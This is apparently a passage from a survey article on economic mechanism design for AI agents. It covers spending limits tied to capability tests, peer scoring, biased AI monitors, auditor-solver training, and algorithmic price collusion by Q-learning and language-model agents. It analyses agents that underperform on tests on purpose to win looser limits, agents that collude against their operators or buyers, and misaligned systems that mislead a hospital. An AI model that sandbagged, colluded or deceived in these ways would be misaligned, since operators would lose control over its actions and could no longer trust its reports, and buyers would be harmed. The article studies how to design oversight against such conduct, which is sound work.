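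Bergemann and colleagues use a nested version, which applies the same test to the agent's report and to its actions afterward. Each report gives the agent a schedule of rewards, which the agent values at the most it could earn under that schedule, including by disobeying. For example, suppose that having a spending limit of $5,000 instead of $500 is worth 8 to a bold agent and 3 to a cautious one. The operator wants to give the bold agent the low limit and the cautious agent the high one. This is impossible if each agent can pose as the other, because the bold agent would need a bonus of at least 8 to accept the low limit, and that bonus would attract the cautious agent too.

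The test for reports applies only to cycles in which each type can imitate the next. If the bold agent is also abler, the operator can make the bonus conditional on a test result that the cautious agent cannot achieve. Each agent then gets the limit the operator intended. Since a weaker agent can never imitate an abler one, no cycle connects them, and a large enough bonus can always get agents to report their ability honestly. A computer can quickly check whether a given plan passes both tests, but finding the best plan is harder.

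### Spending limits that depend on test results

Often an operator cannot offer an agent a bonus and can only decide what it may do. Bergemann and colleagues analyse this case, motivated by AI developers' safety policies, which make a model's release depend on its measured capabilities. Their analysis also applies to spending limits.

Suppose the right amount to spend on an order is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. Only the agent will learn the right amount. The operator's loss is the square of the error, and an agent with a bias of $200 would like to spend $200 too much on every order.

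The best limit for this agent is $800, because that limit binds when the right amount is between $600 and $1,000, a range that averages $800. In general, the best limit is $1,000 minus the bias, for biases up to $500. An operator without an agent would do best to spend $500 every time. An agent with no limit improves on this only if its bias is below $289, but with the best limit, an agent is worth using up to a bias of $500. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly concludes, more generally, that delegating every kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment, while delegating particular kinds can be rational with moderate misalignment if the agent is better informed or can do more.

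Suppose there are two equally common types of agent. The weaker type can place orders of up to $800, and the stronger type can place orders of any size.

| | Bias (weaker, abler) | Best limits if the operator knows the type | Best limits if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abler agents are less biased | $300, $100 | $700, $900 | $700, $900 |
| Abler agents are more biased | $100, $400 | $800, $600 | $708 for both |

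When more capable agents are less biased, the operator does as well as if it knew each agent's type. A more capable agent has no reason to hide its ability, because doing so would get it a lower limit. A less capable agent would like the higher limit but cannot pass the test for it.

When more capable agents are also more biased, the operator would like to give them a lower limit, but they can avoid it by doing badly on the test. To give them no reason to do badly on purpose, the operator must set their limit at least as high as that of weaker agents. The best way to do this is to set a single limit for everyone, which makes testing useless. In the example, the single limit makes the operator's average loss 11% higher than if it knew the agents' types. With limits of $800 and $600, the loss would be 16% higher if the more capable agent passed for the weaker one.

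If bias is highest at medium ability, the best scheme is a mixture in which agents of medium ability share one limit, while very able agents can prove their ability and receive a higher one. All these results are for upper limits only, which are not always the best possible set of permissions, although Bergemann and colleagues found them close to it in simulations. A reward that the agent valued would also change the conclusion, since the operator could offer it to the abler agent in return for revealing its ability and accepting the $600 limit.

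Better tests of ability do not help if all agents are equally able and differ only in bias. As long as no agent's bias is too large, a single limit is then at least as good as any menu of permissions. The best limit is $1,000 minus the square root of the average squared bias. An agent whose bias is equally likely to be $300 or $500 gets a limit of $588, while one with a known bias of $400 gets $600. The operator loses about 3% less with the unpredictable agent, because the limit contains the damage if the bias is $500 and leaves the agent useful if it is $300. At a lower average bias, such as $200, uncertainty makes the operator worse off. Reducing the average bias and reducing the uncertainty each make the other more valuable.

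### Agents that report on each other

An operator with several agents can use what each one knows about the others, an idea from auction theory. In Myerson's example of two bidders with similar values, the seller collects the object's full value by having each bidder also bet on the other's report. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1988 that this works very generally. If a bidder's own value affects what it expects the others' values to be, the seller can design a bet that breaks even for an honest bidder and loses money for a dishonest one. By raising the stakes, the seller can make lying unprofitable and collect the entire surplus, as if it knew every bidder's value.

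Their condition is that no type's expectations are a weighted average of those of the bidder's other types. If one type's expectations were such an average, a bet that broke even for that type would also break even on average across the others, so it could not lose money for all of them. The theorem also requires bidders who are risk neutral and can afford large bets.

Bergemann and colleagues adapt the idea to AI agents, whose rewards may be numbers in a training program that cost the operator nothing. The bets then no longer need to break even, and the only requirement is that different types have different expectations. Under that condition, any behaviour the agents can carry out can be an equilibrium. The reward scores each agent's report by how well the expectations of the reported type predict the others' reports. It also offsets what an agent of that type would gain, according to its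 own preferences, from the intended actions, and it rules out all other actions.

In an example adapted from the paper, two agents research whether to launch a product. Good and bad markets are equally likely. In a good market, both agents get a high signal. In a bad market, one of them, chosen at random, gets a low signal. Both agents always want to launch, while the operator wants to launch only in a good market. An agent with a high signal believes that the other has one too with probability 2/3, and an agent with a low signal is certain that the other's is high. The paper's scoring rule then gives these rewards, multiplied here by nine to avoid fractions:

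| Own report | The other reports high | The other reports low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7 | 1 |
| Low | 9 | −9 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent with a high signal expects 5 from reporting it and 3 from lying. An agent with a low signal gets 9 from reporting it and 7 from lying. Honest reports are therefore an equilibrium, and the operator launches only in good markets.

Honest reports are not the only equilibrium. If one agent always reports high and the other always reports low, neither gains by changing its reports, and the operator never launches. The agents could also agree to both always report high. Each would then earn 7 per round, more than the average of 6 from honest reports, and the operator would launch in every bad market. In a single round, the agreement would fail because either agent could earn 9 by reporting low. In repeated play, the threat of returning to honest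 reports can sustain the agreement, provided the agents see each other's reports and δ, the weight they put on the next round, is at least 2/3.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that the desired outcome is an equilibrium of their general mechanism, but they leave ruling out other equilibria, and thereby deterring collusion, to later work. This gap matters a lot for competing agents, which often meet repeatedly and may be copies of one model that respond to the same situation in the same way. A good outcome in one simulation would not show that the same rules always produce it.

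Competing agents also have different operators, who cannot set the rewards of each other's agents. A marketplace could set fees and permissions for the agents, but it usually cannot control their training.

### Rewards that depend on another agent's action

A different scheme avoids the problem of multiple equilibria but requires a strong assumption about the agents' biases. Suppose one operator has two agents that set the price of the same product in separate regions. Both agents know that the right price is $100, but the operator does not. One agent wants to charge $20 too much and the other $20 too little. The operator knows only that their biases are equal and opposite.

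Each agent loses the square of the difference between the price it chooses and the price it prefers. If the operator also charges each agent 4.5 times the squared difference between the two agents' prices, they choose $102 and $98. With biases of $50 and the same charge, they would choose $105 and $95, so the operator does not need to know how large the biases are. Raising the charge to 49.5 times the squared difference would reduce the $2 error to 20 cents.

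Bergemann and colleagues prove that such coupled rewards can bring both actions as close to the right one as the operator likes, and that the equilibrium is unique. One agent's bias must be a known, decreasing function of the other's that passes through zero, but the biases need not be equal and opposite. The difference between the agents' actions then reveals both biases, and the rewards cancel them.

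A penalty on disagreement achieves little if the operator is wrong about how the biases are related. If both agents want to charge $20 too much, they never disagree, and both charge $120. Copies of one model may well share a bias. If the second agent instead wants to charge only $10 too little, then with the penalty of 4.5 the agents charge $106.50 and $103.50. Bergemann and colleagues leave open what the best rewards would be when the biases have no known relationship. The scheme is also unsuitable for agents of rival sellers, because a penalty for charging different prices would discourage price cuts and help a cartel.

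### How realistic the assumptions are

All of these results treat an agent as if it had coherent preferences. Preferences can simply be a compact description of consistent choices, and Bergemann and colleagues do not claim that an agent must have anything like human desires. They expect commercial pressure to make agents more consistent, and they cite experiments in which GPT models often passed standard tests of consistent choice and larger models' choices fitted a single ranking better. However, measured preferences can change with the prompt, so an operator that sets a spending limit after testing an agent under one set of instructions can't assume that the limit suits the same agent under another.

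The assumption that rewards are free and unlimited is plausible only during training, since a trained AI model may not value a promised reward. But training can change an agent's preferences, whereas the formal model treats them as fixed and adds the reward to them. Peer scoring and coupled rewards depend on rewards, while the results on spending limits do not.

Peer scoring also requires the operator to know what each type of agent believes about the others. If these beliefs differ only slightly between types, the rewards must be enormous. In the launch example, if an agent with a low signal thought the other's signal was high with probability 66% instead of 100%, the penalty for lying would be 2,500 times smaller. The operator would then need rewards 2,500 times larger to outweigh the same temptation to lie. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that current agents may not have sophisticated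 beliefs about one another, and they present the result as a benchmark. They cite a more practical experiment by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, in which another model supplied the predictions needed for scoring. Training on the scores restored most of the accuracy that a language model had lost when it was trained to deceive.

Finally, the operator has to commit to its rules. This is easy when abler agents are less biased, because the operator would choose the same limits even after learning the agents' types. Commitment is hard when abler agents are more biased, because the operator would want to change the limits once it learned the types. After several months of purchases under the common limit of $708, it could probably tell the two types apart and would want to lower the abler agent's limit to $600. An abler agent that expected this would have a reason to imitate a weaker agent's orders. The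 model covers a single round of reports and actions, and its authors expect that rules revised over time will need a separate theory.

### Limiting what an agent knows

An operator can also protect itself by controlling how much information it gives an agent. In a 2025 model by Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang, cited by Bergemann and colleagues, a hospital gives an AI system patient data and receives predictions of who needs treatment. The hospital gains 1 for each patient it treats correctly and loses 1 for each it treats by mistake. It knows what share of patients need treatment, but not how the additional data relate to that need. The system may be aligned, or it may be trying to do as much harm as possible.

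Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the hospital will accept the mistreatment of at most 10%. The hospital should then reveal only data that single out rare groups, making up no more than 10% of patients in total. An aligned system can use such data to identify 10% who need treatment, and a misaligned one can cause the mistreatment of 10%. A misaligned system cannot persuade the hospital to treat the other 90%, because that would seem worthwhile only if at least half of them needed treatment. They would make up 45% of all patients, and the hospital knows that only 30% need it.

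This protection weakens when the hospital knows less to begin with. If 40% of patients need treatment, data that separate them perfectly from the rest let an aligned system treat exactly those patients. But a misaligned system can now reverse the labels and get the hospital to treat the other 60%. The hospital should provide these data only if the probability of misalignment is below 1/3. If the probability is between 1/3 and 1/2, it should provide data that single out just under 20% of patients. Above 1/2, it should provide none.

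Fudenberg and Liang's approach needs neither rewards nor honest reports, so it avoids the question of whether an agent values what its operator offers. It is also more pessimistic, since it guards against a system that seeks the worst result, whereas the agents in the spending example want nearly the same thing as their operator. An operator could combine the two methods, for example by withholding its maximum price from a negotiating agent and also limiting what the agent can spend.

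### Supervisors with their own incentives

Operators that cannot check an agent's work may ask another AI agent to do it, but that agent may be biased too. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, restated here in dollars, a monitor knows the purchasing agent's bias but prefers every order to be $100 too large. The purchasing agent has a bias of $300 with a small probability and otherwise has none. If this probability is below about 9%, the operator should let the monitor choose only between approving the agent and replacing it with a fixed order of $500. Between 9% and 12%, it should let the monitor set spending limits. Above 12%, it should let the monitor design the agent's rewards, although the monitor will use them to make every order $100 too large.

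The paper also constructs a menu of reward schedules that leads to the right order even if the operator knows only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. If the monitor misreports the agent's bias, the agent sometimes places an extreme order that hurts the monitor more than the lie could help it. An honest mistake by the monitor could also lead to an extreme order, which would hurt the operator.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, start from the economics of crime. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the probability and severity of punishment. Becker and George Stigler added in 1974 that enforcers need incentives too, such as rewards large enough to make bribes unattractive. Agarwal and colleagues apply this to a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to check the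 answers. In equilibrium,

probability of an audit = gain from misbehaving / (reward for good behaviour − reward when caught)

probability of good behaviour = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm).

Suppose the solver gains 2 from a persuasive but wrong answer and loses 10 if caught. The auditor gains 5 for a catch, loses 1 for each audit and loses 3 for a false alarm. The auditor then checks 20% of answers, and the solver behaves well 50% of the time. If the penalty for getting caught doubles to 20, the auditor checks only 10% of answers and the solver still behaves well 50% of the time. The auditor checks less often because the penalty is heavier, which cancels the penalty's effect on the solver. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 5 to 45 would instead increase good behaviour to 92%.

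Agents that learn gradually may never settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues vary the rewards during training. In their experiment, a solver based on the small language model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B either wrote a program or declined to answer, and an auditor could propose a test that the program should fail. After each round of training, a separate algorithm chose one of eight sets of rewards based on how well each had worked. The solver initially gave wrong answers on 61.9% of tasks, and this fell to 28.6%. The share stayed around 60% when the rewards were fixed or when there was no auditor in training.

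These results come from a single training run for each method. On 400 tasks from a different benchmark, the solver trained with varying rewards again gave fewer wrong answers than one trained with a fixed reward (57% against 84%). But it declined to answer so often that it solved fewer tasks, and it scored worse on a measure of overall value that took both into account.

Agarwal and colleagues say that an agent has an incentive to do something if training makes it more likely to do it. Unlike Bergemann and colleagues, they do not assume that an agent has fixed preferences. Their method instead needs a reliable way to check afterwards whether an answer was right. In their experiment, they could run each program against known tests. But the operator of a pricing agent sees only the profit from the price the agent chose, not what another price would have earned.

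## Simulations with programmed and learning agents

The theorems so far describe agents that reason well or learn by a method with known properties, but a simulation can put any agent into a market. A researcher can keep the rules fixed and change the agents to find out how much of an outcome comes from the rules and how much from the agents.

### Traders that bid at random

In 1993, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder filled a simulated market with "zero-intelligence" traders, which remembered nothing and did not seek profit. The market was a continuous double auction, the usual design of modern securities markets. Buyers can submit bids and sellers can submit asks at any time, and a trade takes place as soon as a bid is at least as high as an ask, at the price of whichever offer came first. One group of traders named prices at random. In the other, buyers drew bids at random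 between zero and the good's value to them, and sellers drew asks at random between their cost and an upper limit. The second group captured close to 100% of the possible gains from trade, almost as much as people do, while the first group captured less. Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction and requires neither intelligence nor a profit motive.

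For example, two buyers value a good at 10 and 6, and two sellers have costs of 2 and 8. The largest possible total gain is 8, which occurs when only the first buyer and first seller trade. In each round, every trader makes a new random offer between 0 and 10 but never accepts a loss, and the highest bid trades with the lowest ask if they cross. That pair trades first about 80% of the time. Otherwise, a mismatched pair trades first, the other two trade later, and the total gain is 6. If traders can make losses, all four always end up trading, and the total gain is again 6.

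| Random traders | Average total gain | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| No losses, best bid meets best ask | 7.6 | 95% |
| No losses, buyers and sellers paired at random | 7.2 | 90% |
| Losses allowed, either rule | 6 | 75% |

Gjerstad and Shachat argue in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that the ban on losses matters more than the auction in this market, contrary to Gode and Sunder's conclusion. Gode and Sunder called the ban a budget constraint that the market imposes. A market can stop buyers from bidding more money than they have, but it has no information about what a good is worth to them, so the refusal to trade at a loss must come from the traders. Efficiency also depends on how often traders renew their offers, and Gode and Sunder's rules cancelled all unaccepted offers after each trade. In *Importance of Being Intelligent*, Sunder (2022) still attributes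 the capture of gains from trade largely to market rules and structure.

The distinction matters for misaligned agents. Suppose the second buyer's agent has 10 to spend, although the good is worth only 6 to its operator. All four traders now trade every time, which lowers the total to 75%. Whenever this agent buys from the second seller, its operator loses at least 2. A spending limit prevents this only if the operator knows what the good is worth, as in the second-price auction with an overeager bidder.

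Even with the right limits, the total gain can be high when an agent serves its operator badly. When the right pair trades, the total gain is 8 at any price between 2 and 10, but the buyer's operator gains 7.90 at a price of 2.10 and 0.10 at 9.90. If the buyer's agent systematically overpaid, perhaps because the seller had manipulated it, the market's efficiency would still be 100%. To detect such an agent, a researcher has to compare each operator's gain with what an aligned agent would have earned in the same position.

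### Why random traders get prices wrong

Gode and Sunder also reported that prices converged towards the competitive equilibrium, where supply equals demand. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the average price can be far from that level if supply and demand are asymmetric, and that simple probability calculations predict the gap. Suppose each buyer values a good at 10, each seller has a cost of 2, and sellers outnumber buyers. Competition among sellers should push the price down to 2. If random traders meet in pairs, with bids between 0 and 10 and asks between 2 and 10, the average price is 6. It is also 6 if buyers outnumber sellers, although competition among buyers should then push the price up to 10. The same traders would appear to have found the equilibrium in a symmetric market with a competitive price of 6.

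Individual prices also vary widely with random traders. Gjerstad and Shachat measured the standard deviation of prices within a trading period and found a median of 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. The median was 1.74 for slightly more capable agents, which used past offers to estimate how likely each price was to be accepted, then chose the price with the highest expected gain. In this kind of market, simple rules and a ban on loss-making trades can produce an efficient outcome overall, but stable prices require some learning.

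Random traders remain useful as a baseline. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes how researchers use them to isolate the effect of a market's rules and attribute the remaining differences to the traders' behaviour. But this baseline reveals little about what would happen if operators could choose their agents. One random buyer and one random seller that keep drawing new offers eventually complete every worthwhile trade. They therefore exceed Myerson and Satterthwaite's 84% limit for equilibrium trade with uniform values, as honest agents do, but only until an operator switches to an agent that holds out for a better price.

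### Markets as programs and competitions between agents

In 1993, the computer scientist Michael Wellman proposed market-oriented programming, in which programmers use markets to divide resources within a computer system. Each part of the system acts as a buyer or seller, and prices adjust until supply equals demand. Suppose two programs share 10 hours of computing time. At a price of p per hour, the first wants 12 − p hours and the second wants 8 − p. The price settles at 5, so the first gets 7 hours and the second gets 3.

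This works if one designer writes both programs and tells them to take the price as given. If competing operators write them, the first program could claim to want only 10 − p hours. The price would fall to 4, it would get 6 hours, and its gain after payment would rise from 24.5 to 30. The second program would get 4 hours, one more than before, although that hour is worth more to the first.

The Trading Agent Competition, which began in 2000, brought together agents written by different teams. In its first game, eight agents assembled holiday trips for their clients by bidding for flights, hotel rooms and event tickets in many simultaneous auctions. In a later game, six agents ran rival computer manufacturers, buying parts, competing for orders and scheduling production. This was an early simulation of competition between firms run by AI agents. The results of such a tournament depend on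 which agents enter. An agent can win by exploiting a weak rival, and the ranking does not show how it would do after the other teams improved their agents.

### Empirical game-theoretic analysis

Empirical game-theoretic analysis, which Wellman helped to develop, addresses this problem by treating the choice of agent as a game. It is useful when a simulator can calculate what each agent earns but the market is too complicated to solve with equations. The procedure has six steps:

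1. Choose a few candidate strategies. A strategy can be a price, a bidding rule or a complete trained agent.
2. Simulate every combination of these strategies, usually many times.
3. Enter each player's average payoff in a table.
4. Find the equilibria of the game in the table.
5. Search a larger set of strategies for the best response to an equilibrium, for example by training a new agent against it.
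6. If the new strategy earns more, add it to the table and repeat. Otherwise, stop.

According to *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021), Walsh and colleagues published the first such table estimated from an agent-based simulation, for pricing games and auctions, in 2002. Later researchers automated the search for new strategies. They now often use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.

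In the two-firm pricing example, the candidates might be the prices 4 and 6. Each cell gives firm 1's profit, then firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 charges 4 | Firm 2 charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 charges 4 | 32, 32 | 40, 24 |
| Firm 1 charges 6 | 24, 40 | 36, 36 |

The only equilibrium is for both firms to charge 4. The best response to 4 among all possible prices is also 4, so the procedure stops there. If the candidates had been 5 and 6, the table would have had an equilibrium at 5, where each firm earns 35. The search would then have found the best response to 5, a price of 4.25, which earns 36.125. Once 4.25 was added to the table, the equilibrium would move there, the next best response would be 4.06, and the process would continue towards 4.

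*Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) measures how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium by adding up what each player could gain from changing only its own strategy. When both firms charge 5, this total is 2.25 in the full game but zero in a table with only the prices 5 and 6. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) found that even when strategies from several searches are pooled, outcomes far from equilibrium in the full game can look nearly stable in the pooled one.

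Leaving out a type of strategy can change the conclusion. Suppose the firms meet repeatedly and δ, the weight on the next period's profit, is 0.6. The modeller adds the earlier strategy of permanently punishing any price cut from 6. Two firms using this strategy each earn 36 per period, while a firm that always charges 4 against it earns a weighted average of only 35.2. There are now two equilibria, one where both firms charge 4 and one where both charge 6. A modeller who had included only fixed prices would have ruled out a cartel from the start.

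The modeller also chooses the payoffs. If both agents care only about matching the rival's price, charging 6 is as stable as charging 4, but a table of profits would not show this. Profits are the right payoffs for predicting which agents operators would choose. To predict what the agents themselves will do, the modeller needs to know their objectives.

*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of the method, adds that the simulator is only an approximation and that its payoffs contain random error. If profits in a single run had a standard deviation of 10, estimating a difference in profits with a standard error of 0.5 would take 800 runs of each combination of strategies. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Five identical firms with ten strategies each have 2,002 distinct combinations.

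In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman applied the method to random traders. They first found equilibria among a small set of zero-intelligence strategies. They then used reinforcement learning to search a much larger set and found profitable deviations, so the equilibria were not stable once operators could use better agents.

### How a Q-learning agent sets prices

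Much of the recent debate about AI agents and cartels concerns Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. After each period, the algorithm updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next situation).

The learning rate α determines how much weight new experience gets. Suppose the two firms can charge 4 or 6, a situation is the pair of prices they charged last period, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. Both have been charging 6, which earns each 36 per period and is worth 36/0.05 = 720 if it continues forever. One agent's estimate for a price cut to 4 is 680. It tries the cut, earns 40 and reaches a situation where its estimate for the best action is 640, equivalent to 32 per period forever. Its estimate for the cut therefore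 falls slightly, from 680 to 0.85 × 680 + 0.15 × (40 + 0.95 × 640) = 675.2.

A Q-learning agent that always chose the action with the highest estimated value might never discover a better one, so these agents sometimes choose at random, usually less often as time passes. For a single agent in a stable environment, the estimates converge to the correct values under certain conditions. When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment changes as the others learn, and convergence is not guaranteed in general.

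*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two such agents competing in a market with similar products. The agents could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the cartel price, and remembered only the previous period's prices. Each agent therefore had 3,375 estimates to learn, 15 for each of 225 possible situations. The agents were not told to collude and could communicate only through prices. A session ended once neither agent had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods.

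Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, average profits were between 70% and 90% of the way from the Nash equilibrium to the cartel outcome. For the combination that Calvano and colleagues studied in detail, the average was 85% over 1,000 sessions. About a quarter of those sessions ended with both firms charging the same constant price, and the rest ended with different prices or price cycles.

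Calvano and colleagues tested for enforcement by forcing one agent to undercut its rival for one period, then letting both follow what they had learned. The rival typically cut its price by 13% from 1.78 in the next period. Both prices then rose gradually and usually returned to their earlier level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically reduced the deviating agent's discounted profits by 3% to 4%. When the forced cut was small, both agents cut their prices further before returning to the earlier level, which Calvano and colleagues considered evidence of punishment.

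They also tested agents for which a cartel should be impossible. With δ at 0.35, the profit index fell to 16%, and agents without a memory also earned only modest extra profits. An index of zero was hard to reach in any case, because the Nash price was not among the 15 options, and charging the next price above it would already give about 12%. Other changes reduced the index by less:

| Change to the market | Profit index |
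|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| One firm's cost is half the other's | 76% |
| Demand varies at random (larger shocks) | 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

### High prices from too little exploration

Other economists, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023), attribute the same prices to imperfect exploration rather than a cartel, as *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports. This could happen in the two-firm market. Suppose both agents have no memory, consider only the current period's profit, and charge 6. Each estimates that charging 6 earns 36 and charging 4 earns 32, because its rival also charged 4 when it last used that price. With the rival now at 6, charging 4 would earn 40. But if an agent tries it once, its estimate rises only to 0.85 × 32 + 0.15 × 40 = 33.2, so it goes back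 to 6. It needs five such trials before the estimate exceeds 36. If exploration ends before then, both agents keep charging the cartel price, although neither would punish a price cut.

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed that how an algorithm updates its estimates can prevent this. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports their finding that agents that look only at current profit reach competitive prices if they also calculate what the prices they did not choose would have earned. In the example, each agent would calculate every period that a price of 4 would have earned 40, and after five periods it would switch to that lower price without having tried it. This calculation requires a model of demand, which a real seller may not have. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reports that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes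 also found that high prices break down if exploration favours low prices.

Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza call a related process spontaneous coupling. Because each agent's profit depends on both prices, the errors in the two agents' estimates become correlated, and the agents can move to high prices together without any threat. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that they derived a level of exploration below which this can happen, and proved that updating the estimates for all actions at once prevents it. *Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learning firms can also become locked into high prices without enforcement.

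Calvano and colleagues argued that firms would quickly abandon algorithms that fall far short of maximising profit, so only near-optimal ones should worry competition authorities. But two operators whose agents both charge 6 by mistake earn 36 each, more than the 32 they would earn in competition. An operator that looks only at its profits has little reason to replace its agent, and if both operators installed better agents, both could end up worse off.

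### Long training and familiar opponents

Learning took 850,000 periods on average at one typical setting and several million when exploration was extensive. At five minutes per period, 850,000 periods would take about eight years. Calvano and colleagues note that profits began to rise long before learning was complete and that firms could train their agents in a simulator first. This delay is a feature of algorithms that start with no knowledge, whereas language models start with some.

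A simulator is useful only if what an agent learns in it works against a real rival. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained agents with new partners, the profit index fell from 85% to about 20%. Because the agents were still learning, the index then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) argues that learning in a live market is probably too expensive, so researchers should separate training from testing. With learning switched off, agents from different training runs returned to the Nash outcome on average when paired. But when each agent could remember only its own last price, high prices survived a change of partner.

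Evaluating only the final outcome also makes exploration look free. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* describes it as a "costless pre-game" and distinguishes algorithms judged by long-run profit from those judged by total profit, including what they earn while learning. An operator that bears the cost of each experimental price would probably explore less than the agents in most simulations.

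Most simulations also use identical algorithms, but the 2025 paper found that differences in pricing technology can increase collusion. Calvano and colleagues had suspected that programs of the same kind might coordinate more easily. The 2025 results make whether competitors use the same algorithm a poor test of a market's risk of collusion. They also suggest that operators' choice of algorithm deserves as much attention as what the algorithms learn, since an operator can choose a learning rate or exploration schedule for its effect on rivals, just as it can choose an agent's objective.

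### Whether a forced price cut proves enforcement

In 2023, Calvano and colleagues distinguished genuine collusion, sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments, from spurious collusion, in which the algorithms fail to discover that undercutting is profitable. They classified their earlier result as genuine. The case for this depends heavily on the forced price cut, but den Boer and colleagues showed that agents that are neither in equilibrium nor following a punishment scheme can produce the same pattern of price cut, retaliation and return. They concluded that a proper test must check every possible deviation, and did so for markets with only two prices.

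The two-firm market shows why testing a single cut is not enough to establish enforcement. Suppose a firm responds to any cut from 6 by charging 4, then 5, then 6 again, whatever its rival does in the meantime. If the rival cuts to 4.50 for one period and then also charges 4 and 5 on the way back to 6, it earns 40.50, 32 and 35, a total of 107.50, compared with 108 from staying at 6. If the rival instead chooses its best reply in every period, it charges 4.50, 4 and 4.25 and earns 40.50, 32 and 36.125, a total of 108.625, and can then start again. The forced-cut test would indicate enforcement here, although the second plan makes cutting profitable even at a δ of 0.95.

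Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a similar gap in a 2026 audit of 1,024 pairs of trained Q-learning agents. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best plan against the rival's fixed strategy raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Calvano and colleagues had reported that agents lost only 0.2% on average by not playing a best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the 0.2% figure covers only single-step changes, whereas theirs allows any sequence of prices. Training also explains part of the difference, because the average gain fell to 10.4% in five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. Five pairs are too few to establish how large the gain is after full training.

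Both groups also found that in about nine out of ten pairs, prices return to the same long-run pattern from any starting point, but they interpret this differently. Calvano and colleagues took it to mean that the agents had learned to restart cooperation after a disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that such a pair would return whatever caused the disturbance. They confirmed an earlier finding by Epivent and Lambin that a forced price increase provokes the same price war as a cut. A strategy that punishes every departure from an agreed price can still be part of an equilibrium, so this result alone does not rule out enforcement. The profitable deviations are stronger evidence against enforcement.

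Buyers pay the high price either way, but without enforcement it may last only until one operator installs a better optimiser.

### Platform rules that reward price cuts

A marketplace can also change its rules to make high prices harder to sustain. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest used mathematical analysis and simulations with Q-learning sellers to study rules that give sellers more visibility when they cut prices. Both methods suggested that such rules can benefit buyers and the platform, but in the simulations, the gains sometimes required rules that depend on past prices and treat sellers unequally.

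The two-firm market shows why a simple rule may be too weak. Suppose the platform shows buyers only the cheapest seller, and sellers with equal prices take turns. A seller that appears alone sells 18 − 1.5 × (own price) units. At the cartel price of 6, each firm earns 54 when it appears, or 27 per period on average. The rule makes undercutting much more tempting, because a firm that cuts its price by a cent earns almost 54 immediately. But it also makes the punishment harsher, because competition to appear drives the price to zero. A permanent punishment therefore sustains the cartel whenever δ is at least 0.50, slightly below the 0.53 needed without the rule.

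A rule that depends on past prices can weaken the punishment for undercutting. Suppose a seller that undercuts its rival keeps its place until it raises its price or the rival undercuts it by more than 2. A firm can then cut its price from 6 to 2, sell 15 units and earn 30 in every period, compared with 27 if it doesn't cut. The rival could take its place only by selling below cost, so the cut is profitable however patient the firm is, unless the rival is willing to lose money to punish it.

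Under such a rule, buyers who prefer the hidden seller's product can't buy it, and the platform may not want lower prices. When both sellers are visible and charge the cartel price, they sell 12 units for 72 in total. Under the rule with a memory, the remaining seller sells 15 units for 30 in total. A platform that charges a fixed fee per unit would gain, but one that takes a percentage of revenue would lose more than half its income.

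## Language models in pricing and quantity games

Unlike a Q-learning agent, a language model has read about competition and price wars before it sets its first price, and its operator can state a goal in ordinary words. Most of the experiments below put language models into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each period, a firm sells

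100 × A/(A + B + 1)

units, where A = e^(4 × (2 − own price)) and B is the same expression with the rival's price. The 1 represents customers who buy nothing. At the Nash price of 1.47, each firm earns 22.3 per period, and at the cartel price of 1.92, each earns about 33.7. A firm whose rival charges 1.92 can earn about 41 by charging 1.66, so a cartel in this market needs enforcement too.

### Prompts and price wars

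In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each firm its own pricing agent, which used GPT-4 to choose a price in every period. Each agent received its cost, the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Fish and colleagues instructed the agent to maximize long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or tell it that its rival was also a language model. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price as a monopolist.

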